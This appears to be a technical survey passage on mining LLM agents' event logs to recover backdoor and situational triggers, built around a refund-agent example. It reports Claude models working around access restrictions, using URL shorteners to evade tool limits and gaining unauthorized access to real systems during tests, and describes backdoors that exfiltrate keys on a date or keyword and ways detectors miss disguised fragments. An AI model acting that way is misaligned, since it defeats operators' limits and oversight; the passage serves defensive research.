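Event data can represent the order of events in many ways. In *Extracting Rules from Event Data for Study Planning*, Rafiei, Bayrak and colleagues (2023) used records of 1,411 computer science students to look for course sequences that go with good grades. If a student takes a course in semester 5 after a semester off, one column records the semester as 5, another gives the course position 4 because it ignores the break, and a third records that the course came four semesters after the student's first course. Others record whether one course directly or eventually followed another. The different kinds of column were similarly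 good at predicting performance. The choice would matter more for an agent whose trigger is a long wait, because a column that ignores breaks can't show the wait.

The number of columns also grows quickly. An agent with 60 activities needs 60 columns for counts, 3,540 for ordered pairs of different activities, and more than 200,000 for triples.

### Triggers in free text

A customer's message may contain the trigger, such as the word "urgent" or a claim that a manager has already agreed to the refund. Topic labels sort messages by subject, such as late delivery or damaged goods. An embedding represents each message as a list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can group them. Either technique can work if the trigger is closely related to what the message is about.

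A single-word trigger is harder to find. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 messages contain a trigger word, and the agent skips approval for 90% of these and 1% of the rest. If the 100 messages are spread evenly over 20 equal clusters, every cluster has a skip rate of 1.89%, so none stands out. A separate column for each word would reveal the trigger, but the table would need thousands of columns.

The analyst can also have a language model answer a question about every message, such as "Does the customer claim that someone has already approved this refund?" This captures a claim that customers word in many different ways. However, mistakes have a large effect when the condition is rare. Suppose the true answer is yes for 100 messages, with the same skip rates as before, and the model gets 5% of all answers wrong. It then answers yes for 95 of those 100 messages and 495 of the other 9,900, and the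 skip rate among these 590 cases is only about 15%.

### Letting a language model propose the attributes

Someone still has to think of the right question. *Semantic Feature Analysis*, by Hadar Mulian and the three IBM researchers who studied the calculator agents, uses a language model for this as well. The software takes the agent's code and instructions, the users' prompts, and a set of traces labelled as successes or failures. If there are no labels, it can repeat one task many times, group the answers by similarity, and ask a person or a language model which group is desirable. It then analyses each kind of model call separately:

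1. A language model condenses each output into a plain sentence.
2. It compares 20 outputs from each group and names the kinds of content that distinguish them, such as the action, its object or a condition.
3. The software collects all the wordings of each kind of content, clusters them by their embeddings, and makes a yes/no column for each cluster.
4. A decision tree learns which columns separate the groups.
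5. A language model uses the tree and the columns to write corrections, and the software adds these to the agent's instructions.

In a small example, an agent had instructions to reject users who were "unauthorized and untrusted". The wording leaves open whether one of the two is enough. The researchers ran the agent 100 times on an authorised but untrusted user, whom it should have rejected. Of the 98 valid answers, 58 fell into a group that allowed access unless both conditions held, and 37 into a group of refusals. The two most important features in the tree were how the agent refused and how it expressed the condition. After the software added a statement that either condition was enough for a refusal, accuracy rose from 50% to between 86% and 99%, depending on the model.

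The manner of refusal nearly repeats the label. How the condition is expressed is more informative because it leads back to the ambiguous "and". But both features describe the agent's output, not its input. For the refund agent, this method could find the rule about reseller R only if the agent mentioned R in its output, for example by remarking that R's customers need no approval.

The main test used four public benchmarks and compared the method with five prompt optimisers, most of which try out candidate instructions by running the agent again. It also included a control in which a language model rewrote the instructions once. With the largest budget, the scores were:

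| Benchmark | Original instructions | Semantic Feature Analysis | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 0.441 | 0.592 | 0.529 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 0.410 | 0.733 | 0.717 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 0.493 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| GAIA (research tasks with web search) | 0.700 | 0.771 | 0.738 |

Across all benchmarks and budgets, the average gain over the original instructions was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 17.9). Two of the optimisers had results statistically indistinguishable from the method's.

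Better scores are only indirect evidence that the features explain the failures. The design discards trees that do poorly on held-out runs, but using all the trees raised scores by a further 5.9 points on average. Withholding the trees' results altogether lowered scores by only 2.4 points on average, and raised them on IFBench. Corrections can evidently improve an agent even if the features behind them don't reliably separate failures from successes.

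The researchers also measured how often certain faults appeared in failed and in successful runs:

| Fault | Benchmark | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer buried in explanation | HotpotQA | 45% | 0% |
| No recovery after a tool error | GAIA | 61% | 30% |
| Checking step returns the draft unchanged | IFBench | 68% | 55% |
| Summary omits a key name | HotpotQA | 32% | 55% |
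| Agent retrieves the same documents again | HoVer | 80% | 92% |

Repeated retrieval occurs in 80% of failed HoVer runs but is even more common in successful ones, so someone who read only the failed runs might well blame it. Tool errors without recovery look like a better lead, since they are about twice as common in failed runs as in successful runs.

*Semantic Feature Analysis* can't represent numerical values as features, which rules out conditions such as "after 18:00" or "under €20". The researchers also haven't checked whether analyzing a different sample of traces would produce the same features. They measured task scores, so the results don't show how often the method would recover a known trigger.

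### Rerunning a failed case

Another way to obtain two groups is to run the same task repeatedly. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, borrow an idea from software debugging, where code that runs mostly in failing tests is suspect. Their method, FAMAS, repeats a failed task 20 times. A language model converts each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and merges different descriptions of the same thing. FAMAS then scores every action in the original failed run, starting from this formula:

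score = ½ × (failed runs with the action / all failed runs + failed runs with the action / all runs with the action)

It raises the scores of actions that the agent repeats within the failed run and of actions typical of the agent across runs.

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which human experts have marked the decisive error. A method gets credit only if its first choice is right:

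| Method | Right agent | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge, best prompt for each column | 54.6% | 19.7% |
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |

FAMAS was wrong about the action in seven out of ten cases. With 5 reruns instead of 20, it identified an average of 46 actions instead of 54. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, mostly for the reruns and for processing their logs. A variant whose formula depends on having successful runs found the right action in only 2% of cases, partly because some tasks failed every time. GPT-4o is also an old model now. *FALAT* (2026), which searches the dependencies between steps, has since outperformed earlier methods on the same benchmark.

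The refund example shows two problems with this approach. If someone reruns case 4711 twenty times, the agent can be expected to skip approval about 18 times. Every action in the original trace also occurs in all the other runs, so all five actions get the same score. The fault is a missing step, and FAMAS scores only steps that are present. It could do better if the language model described the resulting state as "paid without approval". The reruns also keep the reseller and the time of the request constant, so they can't show that either one matters.

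When a trigger varies between reruns, as a tool error can, the formula can pick it out, but the adjustment for typical actions can reverse the ranking. Suppose the order lookup fails at first in the original run and in 10 of the 20 reruns, and the agent skips approval in the original and in nine of those ten, but never otherwise. The formula scores the failed lookup 0.95 and the routine steps 0.74. The adjustment favours steps that occur in every run, so the routine steps then score 1.72 and the failed lookup only 1.58, and FAMAS would identify the wrong step as the trigger.

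### What attributes chosen in advance leave out

All these comparisons use only the columns that the analyst or a language model has prepared, so they miss conditions outside the case unless someone adds a column for them. Grohs and Rehse suggest adding the weekday and the number of other cases open at the start of the case.

A column can also be too coarse to show the trigger. Suppose the analyst records only whether a request arrived before or after noon, and half of R's requests arrive after noon. The best available rule is then "reseller R, after noon", which covers 500 cases and has a skip rate of 18.8%. Its weighted relative accuracy is 0.0085, almost as high as the 0.0088 of the true rule, so the score is little help in detecting that something is missing. The skip rate is a clearer sign, because the agent still gets approval in about four out of five of these cases. It would make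 sense to compare some of R's afternoon cases with and without approval, including the original messages and exact times, before settling on a rule.

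## Evidence from backdoored and situationally triggered agents

Tests on agents with known triggers can measure whether a method flags a bad run, such as case 4711, or whether it recovers the trigger, here the rule that the agent skips approval for reseller R after 18:00. A detector can flag every skipped approval without using the reseller or the hour. Published studies of backdoored agents mostly measure flagging.

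### Flagging runs by summary features

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) trained classifiers to distinguish backdoored runs from ordinary ones. The 1,198 traces came from agents running on six models, and a backdoor was active in half of the traces. Some agents had examples in their instructions that taught them to collect data from files whenever a request contained a phrase such as "internal report". Others were given altered tools that copied data to a simulated outside address when the agent opened certain files or queried certain tables.

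Sanna reduced each trace to 51 numbers: 10 about timing, 15 about the sequence of steps, 12 about tool use and 14 about data flow. Sanna then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on 160 traces from one model and tested it on 40 held-out traces from each of the six models. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on the same model | Accuracy on other models |
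|---|---|---|
| One model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| Vote among six single-model detectors | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| All six models together | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| All six models, with the model's identity as a feature | 90.6% | 90.6% |

A detector trained on one model was useless on the others. Training on all six models together produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding the model's identity gave the best result across all six, but the gain was only 0.8 points, or about two of the 240 test traces.

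Sanna attributes the failure on other models to features that depend heavily on the model. To measure this dependence, Sanna divided each feature's standard deviation across the six models by its average. The ratio was 0.8 or more for five of the ten timing features but for none of the 15 sequence features, eight of which were below 0.2. The explanation is plausible because two models can take the same steps at very different speeds. However, speed also depends on the provider's servers, and Sanna could not separate their effect from the model's.

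But a feature that is stable across models doesn't necessarily differ between ordinary and backdoored runs. Two of the most stable sequence features, which measure how far steps depend on earlier ones, had a ratio of 0.000, so they may hardly have varied. The sequence features also leave out which steps the agent took. Case 4711 has five steps and four distinct pairs of consecutive steps. A case in which the agent got approval but didn't notify the customer has the same counts, although an alignment would distinguish the two.

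No single feature separated the groups well. For each model's best feature, the two groups' averages differed by only 0.18 to 0.33 standard deviations, so the accuracy came from combining many weak signals. Sanna also reports averages of 12.3 file reads in one kind of backdoored run and 2.1 in ordinary runs, which are hard to reconcile with such small differences unless the number of reads varied enormously from run to run.

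The test was easier than monitoring a real agent. Sanna simulated the backdoors and kept a backdoored trace only if the trigger was present, the malicious action occurred, and at least two features were more than one standard deviation from the average for ordinary traces. The last requirement is weak, since an ordinary trace would have about 16 such features if they followed a bell curve. Still, the selection left out runs in which the trigger had no effect, like the ten refund cases that met both conditions and got approval anyway. Half the traces were backdoored, so the accuracy is a poor guide to what share of alarms would be correct in a log where deviations are rare.

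The classifier also needs about 100 labelled backdoored traces for each model, and someone who suspects an unknown backdoor has none. Conformance checking could label the refund agent's runs, but then the analyst would already know which runs were bad and would have little use for the classifier.

Even with a perfect score in this test, the forest would not have identified a trigger, because none of the 51 features records which phrase the request contained or which file the agent opened. On the refund log, the forest could learn that the 189 cases without approval are shorter than the others, but it could not connect 90 of them to reseller R.

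### When the agents behave normally

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the agents do nothing unusual. Several altered tools each add an encrypted fragment of a program to an otherwise genuine result, and no single agent ever has the whole program. After the agents have finished, a component outside them collects the fragments, reassembles the program and runs it.

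The researchers ran a manager agent and its sub-agents on five openly available models, giving the agents either database tools or tools for weather, news and geography. The 2,082 runs averaged 14 steps each. Of these runs, 1,101 contained no fragment, 553 contained the fragments but the program failed to assemble or run, and the remaining 428 resulted in a successful attack.

After each step, the detector uses statistics on the tool results so far to estimate how likely the attack is to succeed. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left. The program is assembled only after the last step, so this would leave time to stop the run. It raised almost no alarms before the first fragment, when there was nothing to detect.

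The false-alarm rate was 1.1% on runs without fragments, but 27.6% on all runs in which the attack didn't succeed. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 80% of the runs in which fragments were present but the attack failed. An operator would probably want those alarms, since someone had tampered with the tools, but they show that the detector is much better at detecting fragments than at predicting whether the attack will work.

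It recognises the fragments mainly by their appearance. Encrypted text looks random and makes a tool result longer. To find out how much this mattered, Fernandez Arias and colleagues rewrote the fragments in the recorded runs as ordinary English words. They also compared the detector with one that reads only the current tool result. With both set to a false-alarm rate of about 1% on runs without fragments, they flagged these shares of the successful attacks:

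| Fragments | Is length a feature? | Detector reads the run so far | Detector reads only the current result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Yes | 99.3% | 100% |
| Encrypted | No | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary words | Yes | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary words | No | 44.4% | 30.4% |

With encrypted fragments, the earlier steps added little. They helped overall only when the fragments looked like ordinary words and the detector couldn't use length, and even then mostly with the database tools. A classifier that used randomness and similar properties of the text also transferred poorly between sets of tools. Its F1 score was 0.89 when it was trained and tested on both sets together, and 0 when it was trained on the weather, news and geography tools and tested on the database tools. In the second case it still tended to rank successful attacks above other runs, but its alarm threshold was wrong for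 the new tools.

Detectors that look for bad behaviour failed. Two small language models, prompted to classify runs as safe or unsafe, had F1 scores of 0.02 and 0.28. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe agent runs, flagged 92% of runs and had an accuracy of 26%, whereas labelling every run safe would have had an accuracy of 79%. Three outlier detectors trained only on clean runs also did badly, partly because averaging over a whole run diluted a change in one or two steps.

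Conformance checking would probably fail here too. If the workflow doesn't specify the length or content of tool results, every agent follows it and the alignments show no deviations. Decision mining would also have no branch to explain, because the agents make the same choices with and without the fragments. The analyst would have to turn the tool results into attributes and could then check whether unusually long results come from particular tools. Fernandez Arias and colleagues did not test whether this would identify the altered tools.

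### Comparing actions with thoughts and instructions

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, which looks for contradictions within a run. After each step, a language model checks whether the agent's action fits the thought the agent wrote for that step. At the end, the model reconstructs the user's instruction from the agent's thoughts alone and compares it with the real one. If a backdoor changes only the actions, they should contradict the thoughts. If it also changes the thoughts, the reconstructed instruction should contain something the user never asked for.

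Li and colleagues trained agents on examples in which an ordinary word in the request set off a harmful action. The word ".txt" made an agent delete text files, "update" made it delete rows from a database, and "sneaker" made it buy Adidas sneakers. Each agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, and the same model carried out the checks. The table gives the range over the three models and over backdoors with and without altered thoughts:

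| Task | Trigger word | Attacks that still succeeded | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| File management | .txt | 24 to 47% | 3 to 6% |
| Database | update | 2 to 33% | 5 to 10% |
| Online shopping | sneaker | 10 to 48% | 12 to 24% |

When the agent rephrased the request before acting on it, between 46% and 99% of attacks still succeeded, because a request for sneakers is hard to rephrase without mentioning sneakers. The models are old, and newer ones may be better at the checks. With GPT-4o on the file tasks, 12% of attacks succeeded and 6% of benign runs caused a false alarm.

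Some false alarms came from harmless differences in wording, such as "below $40.00" in the instruction and "within my price range" in the reconstruction. Asking the model to explain its verdict lowered false alarms from 38% to 6% in one comparison. ReAgent often misses harmful actions that fit the instruction. For example, if a customer asks for sneakers and the backdoored agent buys Adidas without comparing brands, as an agent without the backdoor would have done, the purchase still matches the request.

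The missing approval in the refund process is a similar case. The customer asks for a refund, the agent writes that the policy allows it, and then the agent pays. The action fits the thought, and the thoughts fit the request, so ReAgent would probably not flag case 4711. The customer never mentioned the approval step, but it is part of the workflow, so conformance checking would flag the case. For an agent with no written workflow, ReAgent could be more useful than conformance checking if the log includes the agent's thoughts.

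ReAgent's explanations can identify the harmful command, but not the word that triggered it. Li and colleagues also tried ONION, which looks for trigger words by finding those that disrupt a sentence. ONION ranked the artificial trigger "cf" first, but it ranked their ordinary trigger words about 21 places lower on average.

An analyst could instead compare the words in flagged requests with those in the rest. How well this works depends on how accurate the flags are. In ReAgent's best database result, the checks flag at most 98% of requests with the trigger word and 10% of the others, so the word "update" would stand out. In the worst shopping result, the figures are at most 52% and 22%. The word "sneaker" would raise the rate of alarms by a factor of at most 2.4, and other words that confuse the checker could easily have a similar effect. Labels from an alignment would work better if the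 workflow is precise enough to produce them.

### Triggers that are ordinary attributes

The backdoors in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* come closest to the refund rule. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to carry out actions such as transferring money or deleting a file under one of these conditions:

- The user's location is a particular place, such as Reykjavik.
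- The user connects from a network address that begins with 172.29.
- The user writes in a particular language, such as French or Arabic.
- The user writes in a formal, bureaucratic style.

The harmful action occurred in about 100% of runs with the trigger and 0% of runs without it, so these backdoors should be easier to find than the refund rule if the log contains the right attribute.

The agent's standing instructions contained both the location and the network address, but OpenTelemetry makes recording those instructions optional. If the log includes them, the location can be used as a column unchanged. The full address would make a poor categorical column, because each user may have a different one. If the analyst stores the address as a single number, the trigger covers one continuous range, which a decision tree can isolate with two tests. A column for the first two parts of the address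 would also work. Software can add a column for the language of the request. Writing style is harder to add, because someone has to think of it before asking a language model to label each request.

The study was not designed to test whether an analyst could find these conditions. In each triggered run, the researchers changed one field and kept the others at harmless values. In a real log, users in Reykjavik would also tend to share a language, a time zone and a network provider, so several of these attributes could predict the harmful action almost equally well.

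Some triggers combine ordinary words. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), each trigger is a set of one to five terms from a particular field, such as "OBS" and "Twitch" for people who stream video. A decision tree can express "contains OBS and contains Twitch" if the table has a column for each word. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has about 12.5 million possible pairs, so testing them all would produce many coincidences. A tree would test far fewer pairs, but it would have to split on one of the words first.

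A date can also be a trigger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SilentCall, in which the agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. From then on, it accompanies the legitimate tool call with another that sends out passwords or keys. The agent made this extra call in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in its reply. Monitoring the tool calls can catch the extra call, and an alignment would show it as a log move. But a log that ends before the chosen year contains no sign of the backdoor. If the log spans the start of that year, decision mining would find a very accurate date rule, but a software update on the same day would produce a rule that looks the same.

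### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

An agent may recognise a trigger and still behave correctly. To count recognition separately from the harmful action, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* trained the model to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", whenever it met the trigger.

Researchers tested a defence for someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. Removing the second backdoor then erased almost all the originals that had survived. In one version of the removal step, the researchers trained the model to mention the known trigger but refuse the harmful action. All three models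 they checked still recognised the trigger every time, although the action had almost disappeared.

A clean event log therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the association. If the refund agent recognised reseller R's evening requests but still got approval, those cases would be identical in the log to all the others. The recognition phrase would reveal the association in these experiments, but the researchers added the phrase for measurement, and a real attacker would have no reason to include one.

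In some experiments, the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own. An analyst who looks for only one type of deviation could miss such a change. Suppose retraining stops the refund agent from skipping approval for R's evening requests, but the agent now sends the customer's details to the wrong address under the same condition. An analyst who checked only for missing approvals would think the retraining had worked. The analyst would need to search for a rule behind each type of deviation, before and after retraining.

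A model's internal activity can reveal a trigger that its actions don't. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a simple classifier used this activity to detect whether an input contained a trigger, with over 96% accuracy on three models. The classifier must be trained on known examples of the trigger and needs access to the model's internals, which an event log doesn't contain. Some of its accuracy may come from other differences between the runs, because even before a trigger appeared, the researchers could predict better than chance which runs would contain one.

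The probabilities that a model assigns to its output are less useful. *BackdoorAgent* found only small and inconsistent differences in these probabilities between triggered and ordinary runs, even when the backdoor worked. It recommends defences that examine the whole run, since a harmful effect may come long after the trigger, with normal steps in between.

### Restrictions as triggers that nobody planted

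Agents also deviate in situations that no attacker arranged. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such actions by its Claude models into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
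- using services that shorten web addresses to get around the limits of a tool for fetching pages

In the last two categories, the agent deviated after meeting a restriction. According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that the agent worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish the task as given. The tasks included ordinary ones, such as searching the web and filling in forms. This fits the results of Lee and colleagues, whose agents broke rules more often when pushed to finish.

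Anthropic's cases suggest a condition but can't show how strongly it predicts deviation. Comparing P(D | C) with P(D | not C) also requires the runs in which Claude met a restriction and stopped, and those in which it met none. If agents meet restrictions in most web tasks, a list of deviations that all followed a restriction would still be weak evidence of a trigger.

A restriction is harder to mine than a reseller because it appears during the run as the result of a tool call, and a later call may overwrite that result in the log. The step names may also not reveal the workaround. If an agent fails to open a page and then opens it through a shortened address, it calls the same tool twice, so the sequence of names is the same as for two ordinary page visits. To find the pattern, the analyst would need columns recording whether the tool refused an earlier call and whether the address belongs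 to a shortening service.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. An analyst could use the other 34 runs as a comparison group. If all the runs started from the same task, no attribute of the task could explain the difference, so the analyst would have to look for a cause in what happened during each run or attribute the difference to chance. With only nine cases, it would be hard to tell which of the hundreds of possible events mattered.

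Four earlier incidents show how an attribute in the records can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts that it believed could involve internet access and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and one of these contained the fourth incident.

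Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this search selected and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. Searching for the condition first made the task manageable, but it worked only because the investigators already knew what the condition was. A decision tree trained on all the transcripts might have identified the name of an outside partner as the trigger instead, because that partner built the tests in which all four incidents occurred.

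One possible explanation was that the models believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it was present in the original runs. Mining a log could have found that the belief accompanied the offensive actions, but Anthropic had to change the input to show that it didn't fully explain them.

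### Which triggers each method could express

Conformance checking can label a deviation but can't find its trigger. Process discovery can show a trigger only if the trigger is itself a step, such as a failed call with its own activity name, and the process model includes the path from that step to the deviation.

The other methods can express more. In the table, "attribute rules" covers decision trees and subgroup discovery, and "event patterns" covers the comparison of step sequences in deviance mining.

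| Trigger | What the log needs | Attribute rules | Data-aware miner | Event patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller and hour | A column for each | Yes | Yes | No |
| User's location | The location from the instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network range | The address as a number or its first parts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language or style | A label for each request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several keywords | A column for each word | Yes | Yes | No |
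| Date | The full date | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier refusal or tool error | The result of every call | Yes, with a column for earlier results | Yes, unless a later result overwrites it | Yes, if failed calls have their own name |
| Content of a tool result | The text, turned into columns | Yes | Yes, unless a later result overwrites it | No |
| A thought of the agent | The reasoning, turned into columns | Yes | Yes | No |

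A "yes" means only that the method could express the rule; it might not find it. A thought may be part of the deviation rather than its trigger. If the agent writes "no approval needed for R" and then pays, a rule based on this sentence is accurate but doesn't explain why the agent wrote it.

Detection also depends on the form of the deviation. A missing approval or an extra call changes the sequence of steps, so the data-aware miner can look for a condition on the new path. A backdoor that makes the agent always choose Adidas leaves the sequence unchanged, because the agent still searches, selects and buys. The data-aware miner and event patterns would both miss it unless the activity's name included the brand. Attribute rules could still find it if the analyst labelled each purchase by brand and trained a tree to predict the label. But the word "sneaker" could predict Adidas purchases without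 a backdoor, since people who want sneakers often buy Adidas. The analyst would therefore have to compare the agent with one that doesn't have the backdoor.

No published study appears to have applied decision mining to a backdoored agent. Researchers have separately recovered known rules from simulated business logs, turned agents' telemetry into event logs, and flagged backdoored runs. No one appears to have tested whether a rule mined from an agent's telemetry matches the planted trigger.

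The backdoors triggered by location and network address would make a good first test, because the trigger is known and the harmful action almost always follows it. A single log would need to vary the location, address and language, along with attributes unrelated to the backdoor. It should also include ordinary mistakes, since a log in which every deviation comes from the trigger would be much easier to mine than the refund log.

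## How much data a rule needs and how to confirm it

Before anyone can check whether a mined rule matches a planted trigger, the log has to contain enough cases in which the trigger occurs. If a condition holds in a share p of cases, the probability that n independent cases all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the condition at least once, this probability has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

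n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln (1 − p)

| Share of cases in which the condition holds | Cases needed to see it once |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same numbers. A log of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no example of a condition that holds in 0.01% of cases.

Seeing a trigger once is not enough to find the rule. In the refund log, triggered skips make up 0.9% of cases, so a sample of 332 cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one. On average, that sample would contain three triggered skips and three chance skips that look the same.

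### How precisely a log shows a rate

Fournier and colleagues use another formula for the share of runs that take a particular branch:

n = Z² p (1 − p) / E²

Here p is the observed share, E is the margin of error, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The calculator study examined a branching point that 122 runs had reached. A margin of 5 percentage points required about 157 runs, which implies a split of roughly 88% to 12%. Being 95% sure of seeing any branch that 1% of runs take required just over 298, or 176 more than the study had. Fewer than half of all runs reached the branching point, so the study needed about 418 more runs in total.

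The skip rate for the 100 refund cases that meet both conditions has a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points requires 139 such cases, and therefore a log of about 13,900 cases.

The formula can give too small a sample size when the branch is rare. For the overall skip rate of 1.89%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires only 29 cases, but 58% of samples that small would contain no skip. A margin of 0.5 percentage points is more useful and requires about 2,850 cases.

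### Conditions that never occurred

No method can mine a rule from a log if the rule's condition never held in that log. A tester can add the missing cases by running the agent on invented requests in a sandbox, a copy of the system where payments aren't real.

Suppose a tester wants to vary twenty attributes with ten values each. Trying every combination is impossible, but a rule with two parts needs only the right pair of values. Each request contains 190 of the 19,000 possible pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 well-chosen requests. If the tester gets close to that minimum, covering each pair five times takes about 500 runs. Five of those runs would combine reseller R with an evening request, and the agent would skip approval in at least four of the five about 92% of the time. Ordinary business would also produce about five such examples in 500 cases, but the tests cover other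 pairs that it may never produce. The tests can still miss a rule that depends on a keyword or date the tester didn't include.

Repeating each request many times can reveal behaviour too rare for an ordinary test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a fixed request leads to unwanted output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and found that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. They could therefore fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to forecast the risk among many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

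The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as later ones. If the refund agent's test set contains none of R's evening requests, every skip probability in it is near 0.01, and extending the line would not predict a jump to 0.9.

### How many flags are right

Sanna gives an example of how the backdoor classifier would do in practice, with 10,000 sessions a day, of which 1% are backdoored. With a recall of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7.1%, the counts are:

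| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 93 |
| Ordinary | 9,900 | about 703 |
| All | 10,000 | about 796 |

Only about 12% of the flags are right. Sanna reports 92.9% precision for the detector in this example, but that figure comes from test data in which half the traces were backdoored. At that precision, about 7 of the flags here would be false, not 703. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1%.

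Even so, an analyst could use these flags to look for a trigger. If all 100 backdoored sessions came from one customer, 93% of that customer's sessions would be flagged, compared with 7.1% of the rest, an obvious difference. The difference would be less obvious if the false alarms were also concentrated, for instance among unusually long requests, because mining would then find a rule about long requests that described the detector's mistakes rather than the agent's behaviour.

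### Thousands of candidate rules

Searching thousands of conditions is likely to produce false discoveries, which Hämäläinen and Webb define in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) as patterns that appear in the sample but don't hold in the wider population. A single test usually requires a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the condition made no difference, of 0.05 or less. Testing 1,000 random rules at this threshold yields about 50 false findings (Liu, Zhang and Wong, *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, 2011). The refund log has 200 single conditions and 19,000 pairs, so we would expect up to 960 false findings.

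Liu and colleagues compare several corrections:

- *Bonferroni* divides the threshold by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false finding.
- *Benjamini-Hochberg* limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × i / n, where i is its position, and accepts it and all those before it.
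- *Permutation* shuffles the labels many times, so that no real rule remains, and uses the p-values from the shuffled data to set the threshold.
- *Holdout* searches for rules in one half of the data and tests only the promising ones on the other half.

With Bonferroni, the threshold for 19,200 candidate rules is 0.0000026. A rule for a strong trigger can pass with very few cases. Suppose the 500 sandbox runs contain nine skips, four of them among the five runs with R in the evening. If the skips had nothing to do with the reseller or the hour, the probability of at least four in those five runs would be about 0.00000024, so the rule would pass. With three skips in the five runs and five elsewhere, it would fail. The earlier example of nine skips in ten triggered cases, among 100 chance skips, also passes easily, although the data-aware miner would drop that rule because of its low kappa.

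Weak rules are harder to find. Liu and colleagues planted one rule in each of 100 artificial datasets of 2,000 records. The rule covered 400 records and raised the share of one label from about 50% to 60%. Without correcting for multiple testing, they always found the planted rule, but they also found at least one false rule in every dataset. When they limited the chance of any false finding, they found the planted rule in almost every dataset with the permutation method, in 44 with Bonferroni, and in fewer with holdout. When the rule raised the share to only 55%, they couldn't find it with any of the corrected methods, while at 70% they found it with all of them. The permutation method can take tens of times as long as the simple corrections.

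A correction doesn't help the analyst choose between overlapping rules. In the refund log, "reseller R" and "after 18:00" both pass on their own, because each group includes the 90 triggered skips. The number of tests must also include the conditions the analyst tried and abandoned. Someone who tries 17:00, 17:30 and 18:00 as the cut-off and reports only the last has run three tests.

### Testing the rule on later cases

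A later period of the log is a better holdout set than a random half. If many skips come from a single outage or a wrong note in the agent's memory, a random split puts some of them in each half, and a false rule based on them passes the test.

The analyst could mine the first nine months of the refund log and write down the rule before looking at the last three months. About 25 of the 2,500 later cases should meet both conditions. If the rule holds, there should be 22 or 23 skips among them, compared with about 0.5 at the average rate. The analyst is now testing only one rule, so the ordinary significance threshold of 0.05 is enough. If several rules survive the first stage, the analyst has to correct for multiple testing only across those.

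A rule that was true can still fail this test if the agent's model or instructions changed in the meantime, so the analyst should compare the versions recorded in the two periods.

### Changing only the suspected attribute

A rule that holds in later cases is still a correlation, and other causes could produce the same log. All of R's refunds might go to the same bank account, and the agent might respond to the account rather than the name. Or R's refunds might go to an approver who leaves at 18:00, and the agent might pay when it gets no answer.

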